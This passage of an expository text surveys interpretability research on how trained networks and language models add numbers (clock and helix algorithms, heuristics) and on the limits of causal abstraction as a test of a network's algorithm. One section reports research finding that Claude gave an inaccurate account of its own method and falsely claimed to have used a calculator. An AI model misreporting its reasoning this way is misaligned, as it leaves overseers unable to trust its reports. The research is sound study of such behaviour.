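Even an explanation of where a feature came from needs evidence, because some features may be side effects that never improved the score. Biologists have long criticised colleagues who invent a purpose for every trait, and McCoy and colleagues accept that explanations of language models could go wrong in the same way. The comparison between nutcrackers and jays helps because the birds are related but rely on stored seeds to different degrees. Langosco and colleagues could make a better comparison by training networks that differed only in how often the coin moved. McCoy and colleagues could not retrain GPT-4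 on text in which 29 was as common as 30, because they could use it only through OpenAI's servers.

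## Algorithms recovered from trained networks

Researchers can look for a network's algorithm directly if they have access to its weights, which McCoy and colleagues did not have for GPT-4. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". Addition is a good test of whether this is possible because we already know several algorithms for it, so we have some chance of recognizing one in a network.

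### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues achieved the clearest success in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer, with one attention layer and 512 hidden units, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 *modulo* 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The answer for 100 and 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The sums wrap around like hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

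Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30° further round, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding these angles gives 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, and 1 is at 30°. The network does much the same, but with five circles that space the numbers differently. On circle k, the number a is at the angle w_k × a, where

w_k = 2πk/113

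and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on the circle. To add two angles in this form, it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score. If we ignore the different weights that the network gives to its circles, the score is

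score(c) = Σ cos(w_k(a + b − c)), summing over the five values of k.

A cosine is never larger than 1, and all five equal 1 when c is the correct answer.

For 100 + 50 on the circle with k = 14, each step is 14/113 of a turn. Ignoring complete turns, 100 is at about 140° and 50 is at about 70°. The cosine identity gives

(−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94) ≈ −0.86,

and the sine identity gives about −0.50. These are the cosine and sine of 210°, which is where 37 is on this circle, so 37 scores 1. But 45 is only 3° away from 37 and scores 0.998. The circle with k = 35 separates them, because 45 is almost opposite 37 there and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

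Repeating patterns in the weights first suggested this algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues then checked its steps. For example, they measured the combination of hidden units that the output weights use as the cosine for k = 14. As a and b varied, its value was close to

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb),

which is the cosine identity multiplied by about 44. The scoring formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

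They also intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's errors much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except those five frequencies from the scores reduced the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by 70%. Blocking the ten combinations of hidden units that carry the cosines and sines made the network do worse than random guessing.

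This is the kind of explanation Marr wanted from the algorithmic level, and it shows why the network's output should be correct even for pairs that nobody has tested.

The network developed this algorithm during training, without anyone specifying it. Early on, it got all the training pairs right and did badly on the rest, as if it had memorized a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the circles had begun to form after about 1,400 passes, while the table was still there. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the table. They attribute this to a penalty on large weights that they had included in training, which favoured the circles because they needed smaller weights than the table did. Without this penalty or a similar one, the network never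 switched from the table to the circles.

### Two algorithms for one function

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They gave the name "Clock" to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found. A standard one-layer transformer learned the Clock, but one with constant attention learned a different algorithm, which they called the "Pizza".

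The Pizza algorithm also puts the numbers on a circle, but then finds the point midway between them. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 are at 30° and 90°, so their midpoint is inside the circle in the direction of 60°. The midpoint of 8 and 8 is 8 itself, at 240°, in the opposite direction. Both pairs add up to 4 on this clock, and every such pair has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line is nearest to the midpoint.

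This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The scores on one circle are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides.

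Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the correct answer's score depended on a − b, and in the network with constant attention it did. When they cut that network down to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network got only 33% of sums right with one circle but 91% with three, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

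Which algorithm a network learns seems to depend on what it can easily compute. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention can provide, while the Pizza requires only absolute values, which ordinary units can easily compute. As Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and network width, the networks switched sharply between the two, and some learned other algorithms that did not use circles. The function, data and objective were the same throughout, so nobody could have worked out the algorithm from those alone.

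*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the different solutions networks learn are all instances of a single abstract algorithm. This need not conflict with the findings of Zhong and colleagues. The Clock and the Pizza share their first step and most of their scoring formula, so whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we include, as with Seiller's two versions of Euclid's method.

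Modular addition was also a fortunate choice, because trigonometry supplies a formula to look for. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that an exact analysis would be harder for other modular operations, since some have no such formula. For ordinary addition, researchers have recovered something closer to the school method. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* describes a one-layer transformer that works out the digits of a sum in separate parallel streams, with different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports training an accurate network for six-digit sums and reverse-engineering it.

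### Three accounts of addition in language models

These networks only did addition, whereas a language model learns addition along with everything else that helps it predict text. Researchers who studied how language models add at first reached quite different conclusions.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights. They gave it problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activations at a time with its activations from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", to see which replacements affected the answer. A few parts of the attention layers copied the numbers and the operation to the last position in the text, where the feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produced the answer.

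They then examined the 200 most important units in each of 16 layers. Many responded to simple patterns. One was strongly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, several units each raised the score of 158 a little, and together they gave it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and sorted 91% of the important units into types of heuristic. When they switched off all the units of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted that heuristic, and by less on other problems.

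In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a much tidier method in three models, including two of the same models. They described each number a from 0 to 99 by nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. As a increases, its position moves steadily along a line while going round four circles, so they called the shape a generalized helix.

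To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum, a + b, with the wrong value for a, then replaced the activations for that number with the helix's values for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they used the real activations. Using values computed from nine powers of a (a, a², a³ and so on) instead of the helix raised it by only 3.1. They concluded that the model adds by rotation, like the Clock. Attention moves the helices for a and b to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

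But they could not isolate the computation that combines the two helices. They suspect it uses the trigonometric identities, but their evidence is mostly about the representations before and after that step. The helix for a + b also had less effect on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), on the website Transformer Circuits Thread, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced the links between *features*, which are patterns of activation that researchers can often label, as the model added 36 and 59. They found two paths:

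- One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates another for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates another for sums ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already described a similar division, in which a model uses slowly repeating features to estimate size and quickly repeating ones to work out properties such as whether a number is odd or even. However, it attributed the odd-or-even computation mainly to the attention layers, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention mostly moves numbers around.

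Claude also uses the last-digit feature outside arithmetic problems. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and Claude can predict that year in a citation by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The three accounts cover different amounts of behaviour, and the figures measure different things:

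| Account | Main model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Keep the important components and replace the rest with averages | 96% of normal performance |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Replace the activations of important units with values from fitted formulas | About 75% of the performance with real activations |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Change features in individual examples | The expected changes, with no overall figure |

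The 96% shows that Nikankin and colleagues had found the right parts of the model. It does not measure how well heuristics explain addition, because the components they kept were the model's own. Kantamneni and Tegmark used a harder test, because their formulas had to replace the real activations. Anthropic acknowledges that the method used to study features in Claude reveals only part of what happens in the model.

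### How Claude describes its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but when the researchers traced the answer again, they found the same two paths as before.

They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain sums from the many explanations in its training text. It learned to add through adjustments to its weights, and nothing made the explanation match the method. A model's description of its method can therefore accurately describe how people add and still be wrong about the model.

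A model's account of its reasoning is sometimes accurate. In another test, Claude wrote out its reasoning for a problem that required the square root of 0.64, and the features showed that it had worked out the square root of 64. But when a harder problem required the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. For 36 + 59, the answer was right whether or not the account was accurate, so only evidence from inside the model could distinguish an accurate account from a plausible one.

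### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what month is six months after August. The model appears to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February. Earlier researchers had found that it represents the months in a circle, but it does not appear to answer by going six steps round that circle.

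Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving activations between problems. When they took the part of the activations that carries the sum from "6 + 8 =" and inserted it into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved the same part from the August question into an unrelated addition problem, the model answered 14, or occasionally 114, but never a month. This worked for over 60% of the month questions. It even worked for many questions that the model had got wrong. For example, when asked which month is twenty months after October, the model could reach the correct sum of 30 but then fail to convert it to June.

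The circle of months shows how probes can mislead. A probe easily finds the circle where the model processes the word "August", but the circle is missing where and when the model does the addition.

The addition depends heavily on 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the units in that layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other units of the same kind in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 units fall into groups, each of which works with one repeating period: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the work by the AI company behind it, shows how the shorter periods handle 6 + 8:

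| Period | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of 8 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The longer periods determine the tens.

Individually, these units look like a bag of heuristics. In questions about the time of day, for example, part of one unit responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and another part responds when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. Each unit in the period-5 group also pushes the result in some direction on the same circle, and these pushes add up to the angle for the correct remainder. Nikankin and colleagues were probably right about what many single units do, and Kantamneni and Tegmark were probably right about what groups of them achieve.

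The mistakes fit this picture too. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B's wrong answers tend to have a wrong digit rather than being close in value, so 585 would be a more typical mistake for 485 than 487. The stray answers of 114 also resemble the errors of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which often counted exactly 100 too few items. A model that represents numbers on circles with periods up to 100 could easily be off by exactly 100, although nobody has shown that this happened in Gemini.

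Some of the evidence is weaker. Feucht and colleagues could change the model's answer by directly moving its position on the circles, but only after enlarging the circles to ten times their normal size. Goodfire therefore calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". Feucht and colleagues also studied only one model, and did not find out how it converts 14 to February. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

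### Whether a bundle of heuristics is an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorization. By a robust algorithm they meant something like column addition, which works for numbers of any size. Marr's algorithmic level requires only a representation and some steps, and a bag of heuristics has both. The steps are to check which rules fit the problem, add up their support for each answer, and choose the answer with the most support. Marr and Poggio's first stereo algorithm also added up support from many units.

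"Add up the votes" is too general a description, because it fits almost any network. Davies and Khakzar made the same complaint about calling a network's arithmetic its algorithm. If the bundle of rules explains anything, the explanation must depend on which rules it contains and whether they let us predict something.

A short list of rules can be enough to identify a sum. Suppose one rule selects even numbers, another selects numbers that leave 4 when divided by 5, and a third selects numbers from 10 to 19. Only 14 fits all three. A system with 2 rules for odd and even, 5 for remainders and 20 for ranges of ten could identify every sum from 0 to 199 with 27 rules, whereas a table listing the sum of every pair of numbers below 100 would need ten thousand entries. These rules would be a perfectly good algorithm for sums in that range if each one responded when it should. A system in which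 some of them were unreliable would be carrying out the same algorithm badly.

The list of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues compiled predicts which problems the model's accuracy will drop most on when someone switches off a type of heuristic, but it is much less useful for predicting the model's ordinary mistakes. The problems the model got wrong had more relevant heuristics on average than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected them to have too few. The heuristics supported the correct answer slightly less on the problems it got wrong, which is a small difference to base a prediction on.

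*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) argues that language models use a single heuristic to decide whether to carry, which is to look only one digit ahead. When a model writes the answer to 347 + 255 from left to right, the hundreds digit depends on whether the tens carry. The tens digits add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do, and the units are two digits ahead, where the heuristic doesn't look. With two numbers, the carry is uncertain only when the next digits add up to 9, which is true of 10 of the 100 possible pairs. With three numbers, the units can carry 2, so the carry from the tens is also uncertain when the tens digits add up to 8, 18 or 19. In total, it is uncertain for 200 of the 1,000 possible triples. If models use this heuristic, they should do fairly well with two numbers and worse with more, which is what Baeumel and colleagues found.

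A heuristic, or a bundle of them, can be an explanation at the algorithmic level, and the more it predicts, the better the explanation. Showing that there is nothing tidier to find is harder. Marr made this point about Type 2 theories, and the work on Llama supports it, since researchers saw the order only when they grouped units by period. Nikankin and colleagues warned that they had defined the types of heuristic by what people could recognize.

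The helix account may apply only to addition and closely related operations. In Llama 3 8B, nearly half of the units important for each arithmetic operation were not important for the others. In GPT-J, the helix worked well for subtracting 23, but it did worse than a general-purpose statistical summary of the activations for multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5 and rounding down. A bag of heuristics may be the best available account of those two operations for now.

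### Networks that start as an algorithm

Recovering these algorithms took a lot of work, so some researchers have tried to build networks whose trained weights are easier to interpret. A common approach is to design each layer to match one step of a known algorithm and then train the weights as usual. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) object in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* that the algorithm describes the architecture but may no longer describe the trained network, because training can move the weights anywhere. They call this the "algorithmic alignment gap".

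Their remedy is to start with weights that carry out a known algorithm exactly, and then limit how far training can move them. An engineer could do this with the smallest adding network by setting both weights to 1 and letting training change each by at most 0.1. The trained unit would still roughly add, whatever data it learned from. Zhang and colleagues instead limit the total distance that all the weights move.

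The method was tested on images of textures rather than on addition. The network starts as a scattering transform, which measures patterns in an image at different scales and orientations and averages them over an area. This design follows Julesz's theory of textures. Marr's doubts about that theory don't apply here, because the designers built these statistics into the network.

Limiting how far the weights move may also help the network perform better on new images. Zhang and colleagues derived an upper bound on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. The bound is proportional to R/√M, where R is the greatest distance the weights can move and M is the number of training examples. Halving R therefore lowers the bound as much as using four times as many examples.

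The method requires an algorithm that is already close to a good solution. Engineers have one for adding and perhaps for recognizing textures, but not for writing an essay. A limit on total distance also doesn't protect every step equally, because most of the permitted change could fall on a few important weights. Researchers would still have to examine the trained network to find out which parts of the original algorithm remained.

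## Whether a trained network has one correct algorithm

Many algorithms can produce the same outputs, so a trained network can match an algorithm's outputs without running that algorithm. *Causal abstraction* sets a stricter standard by also comparing how the network and the algorithm respond when someone interferes with the calculation.

### Swapping values between inputs

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match each of its intermediate values with a part of the network that plays the same causal role. Changing the value must always affect the output in the same way as making the corresponding change in the network. Geiger and colleagues test this with *interchange interventions*. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace the activations in one part with those the same part has for another input, the source. They then make the corresponding swap in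 the algorithm and compare the outputs.

For example, suppose we think a network adds x, y and z by first computing S = x + y and then adding z, and that a certain group of units holds S. Let the base input be 1, 2, 3 and the source input 7, 1, 5. If we are right, replacing the units' base values with their source values changes S from 3 to 8, so the output should be 8 + 3 = 11. If the units held y + z instead, the output would be 1 + 6 = 7, and if they held the whole sum, it would be 13.

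One swap may not distinguish between two algorithms. If the source were 4, 5, 6, an algorithm that computed x + y first and one that computed y + z first would both predict 12, as 9 + 3 and 1 + 11. The definition therefore requires the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. Three digits from 0 to 9 already give 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, so for larger tasks researchers test a sample. They report the percentage of swaps that match the algorithm's prediction, called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

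Geiger and colleagues tried the method on two networks that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The network that got 88% of the test cases right partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase, and the one that got 46% right did not. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) later brought many other methods under the same theory, including circuit analysis and steering a model by changing its activations, so any weakness in the test affects much of the field.

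### 45,000 explanations of one small network

A network can pass the test for more than one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR out of simpler logical steps, such as

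(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a).

The intermediate values differ, although the outputs are the same:

| Inputs a, b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network had two layers of three units each between its inputs and its output. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then worked out which logical step each unit in a circuit could be carrying out, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

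One unit can have two interpretations. For example, a unit that adds two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the unit computes "a or b". If we raise the threshold to 1.5, it computes "a and b".

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms and then looking for units that matched each algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 ways to match units to values that passed every interchange test, including some for each algorithm.

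The problem grew with the size of the network. Increasing each hidden layer from two units to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

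Some of these explanations barely conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different units, and two circuits might differ only by a unit that has no effect. The 159 matches are more troubling because they include two different algorithms, and the test gives no reason to prefer either.

### Different circuits in language models

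Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can extract circuits repeatedly and compare them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with five models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The models were given a copying task in which they had to produce D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers used five sets of tokens: four groups ranging from common to rare, and one mixture in which common tokens appeared more often. They ran three extractions for each set in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

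The circuits looked specialized. For example, those for rare tokens were consistently larger. But connections found only in the circuits for one group of tokens also helped with the other groups. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even circuits extracted for the same group differed between runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the extraction method picks one of many equivalent circuits.

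They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and found that the circuits for the two rules worked differently.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect equivalent circuits. A model's answer depends on a sum of contributions from many connections. Forty connections have about a trillion possible subsets, so some very different subsets will add up to nearly the same total. If the model's top answer scores far enough above the others, the small differences between these totals won't change it.

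However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits for the same task that resulted from different but defensible choices by the analyst, and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore can't tell from a diagram whether two circuits are rivals, and have to test each circuit on the inputs used to find the other.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

So far, each value in an algorithm has corresponded to particular units. But trained networks often spread information over many units, so researchers usually express the activations in new coordinates before making a swap. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation for this purpose, much like turning a map so that a diagonal road runs straight up the page.

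Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers allow any reversible translation, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. Their assumptions are fairly mild: each layer preserves all the information about the input and can still lead to any output, and the network has enough units to hold the algorithm's values.

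Their experiments went further than the theorem by including untrained networks, which cannot perform the task. In one task, a network receives two pairs of objects and must output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. With random weights and a complex translation, interchange intervention accuracy was above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

In another task, a language model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose "Juana". Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million weights, before any training.

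This is possible because a powerful translation can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. An untrained network's activations still contain the input in scrambled form, so the translation can recover the input, work out what the algorithm would do, and produce activations that lead to the right answer. Elaborate probes have the same weakness.

A perfect translation may still be hard to find. Sutter and colleagues tested three algorithms for the task with pairs, and one stayed at around 50% even with complex translations. They think their translations were not powerful enough.

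### Rocks and word processors

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made a similar argument in 1988, claiming that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, as Shagrir notes in *computation implementation cognition*.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument, which compares a program that alternates between two states, A and B, with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in the same physical condition twice, because its surroundings keep affecting it slightly. We can therefore label all its conditions during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and all the others "B". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the program does.

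Chalmers objects that a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition with no label. The program may also have states that it doesn't reach on a particular run, and Putnam's labels don't include those.

But Chalmers found that this requirement is too weak on its own. Suppose one part of the rock works as a clock, reliably passing through a series of states, and another works as a dial, staying wherever someone sets it. We can use the dial to represent different starting points and the clock to represent the steps that follow. The rock would then run every program that takes no input, even by the stricter standard. Chalmers therefore also required a program's states to have several parts, each corresponding to a part of the object.

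Causal abstraction seems to meet these demands, since it matches parts of the algorithm with parts of the network and checks what would happen if their values changed. The theorem about neural networks shows that this still leaves too much freedom in choosing the parts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) therefore describes the theorem as a stronger version of the old argument.

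### Allowing only simple translations

The obvious remedy is to forbid complicated translations, and most researchers allow only linear ones, which add, subtract and rescale activations. For the largest Pythia model in the experiment, the accuracy of linear translations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas complex translations were accurate from the start. Sutter and colleagues felt that this favoured linear translations but could not give a formal argument for it. Some small networks also represent things in ways that no linear translation can capture, and other networks might too.

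Linear translations can mislead too. Consider again the tiny network whose three units compute x + y, the whole sum, and z, and whose output copies the second unit. An intervention showed that the network doesn't use the first unit, but suppose we define

S = second unit − third unit.

S is the whole sum minus z, so it equals x + y. For the base 1, 2, 3, S is 6 − 3 = 3, and for the source 7, 1, 5, it is 13 − 5 = 8. We put the source's S into the base, keeping z at 3, by setting the second unit to 8 + 3 = 11. The output is then 11, as it would be if the network computed x + y and then added z. The same holds for every pair of inputs.

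The network passes the test for an algorithm it doesn't seem to run. We obtained x + y by subtracting z, which we read from a unit that has no effect on the output. If we deleted that unit, the network would still give the right answer, but a network that added z at the end would not. The definition allows us to say that deleting the unit also changes S by just enough to keep the output the same, but the algorithm would then be a poor way to predict the effects of damage.

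*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar cases in real language models. It starts with the rule that a verb is singular after "man" and plural after "woman", which no competent English speaker follows. A model may have one direction in its activations that separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another that pushes the next verb towards singular or plural. A linear translation can link the two, so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb. The paper reports such a translation in a Pythia model, although the model doesn't normally connect the two directions.

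Sutter, Yao and colleagues also tested a more plausible rule, one that many people would expect a model to follow: carrying in school addition. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry, while 18 + 11 does not. If Llama 3.1 8B stores the carry as a separate value, replacing that value with the one from 18 + 11 should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had tried to find such a value with rotations and failed. Sutter, Yao and colleagues allowed a slightly more flexible translation, which also stretched or skewed two dimensions, and the swaps began to work.

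When they then removed those two dimensions from the model's activations, its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 require a carry, so a model that relied on this value should have got far more sums wrong. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the result isn't conclusive. But the same information about carrying could also be used to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which is not what a carry does. Feucht and colleagues' account of this model, in which it combines remainders for several periods, doesn't include a carry either.

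### Success on new inputs

Another remedy is to test a match on inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complex translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it did badly. It had apparently memorized facts about the first set rather than finding a value that the model uses for names in general.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements any algorithm that matches it under some translation, but deny that every such match is a good explanation, since we usually want to explain more than the behaviour we have already seen. Suppose a child is shown two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether both pairs are the same or both are different. If she does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, she should do equally well with a pair of arrows, provided she can tell up from down.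 A match that holds only for shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this.

How much the test proves depends on how new the inputs are. The swaps of the supposed carry in Llama worked on sums held back from training, but these were still two-digit sums in the same format. Success on held-back examples therefore rules out simple memorization more convincingly than it rules out a false algorithm.

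### Accepting more than one description

Méloux and colleagues consider whether we need a unique explanation. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics describe different quantities but make the same predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any description that lets us do so may be good enough.

This is most persuasive when the descriptions differ only in detail. Two circuits may carry out the same algorithm, and two algorithms may draw on the same information and so share a description at level 1.5. It is less persuasive when the descriptions imply different results for a test we could run. The two descriptions of the tiny adding network imply different results for deleting its third unit, so it would be premature to call both correct before trying the experiment.

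### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers may be able to show that two networks work in the same way without first deciding how they work. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They can't examine every such network, so they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour in question.

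They then compare activations. If networks 1 and 2 work in the same way, network 1 should be no more similar to its own variants than to network 2. Each round makes this comparison once for each network and counts how often the variant is closer. If s is the total after n rounds,

score = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

With 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. If the variant is closer in about half of them, s/n and the score are both about 1. If it is closer in all 200, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

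Sun and Toneva tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that count its numbers, built a transformer for each, and made 100 variants of each transformer. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The method therefore seems to detect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

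On the task of completing sentences with the right name, pairs of models from the same family scored an average of 0.73 for Pythia and 0.92 for OpenAI's older GPT-2, but pairs with one model from each family averaged only 0.13. Other researchers had already found different circuits in the two families. If a small model works the same way as a large one, researchers could study the small one instead.

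Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 predicts text with how it identifies parts of speech. The average score was 0.48 across all tokens, but clearly higher for closing brackets and end-of-sentence punctuation. The higher scores make sense if predicting those tokens depends mostly on grammar.

The method still has some of the earlier problems. To make variants of a language model, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts were irrelevant to the task, so they relied on published circuits. If a task has several valid circuits, someone who started from a different one would alter different parts and might get a different score.

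### Rules for drawing conclusions

Hu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (November 2026), argue that the field has many ways to look inside networks but no shared rules about what the results show. They suggest that researchers keep five questions apart:

- Is the right thing to study a single unit, a circuit, or a pattern across many units?
- Does the network use the information that it contains?
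- What does a part do, beyond having some effect?
- How do the parts depend on one another?
- What stays the same when the details change, for example in a network trained from different starting weights?

They add that every answer depends on how researchers measure. For example, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested the same neurons in two standard ways, by setting their activations to zero and by replacing them with activations from other inputs, and the two methods gave completely different results.

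Hu and colleagues take many of their warnings from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a particular region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers if the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden change seems to have disturbed other regions that the song depends on, so the disruption does not show that the silenced region is needed for singing. Likewise, an intervention on a network can change its output without revealing what the altered part normally does.

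To find that out, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what the part is supposed to do and predicting what else an intervention should change or leave alone. Someone who thinks Llama stores a carry could predict that removing it will make Llama get 27 + 64 wrong but not 18 + 11. The rules do not specify how many such predictions must succeed before researchers can say the network runs the algorithm.

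## The information a trained network draws on

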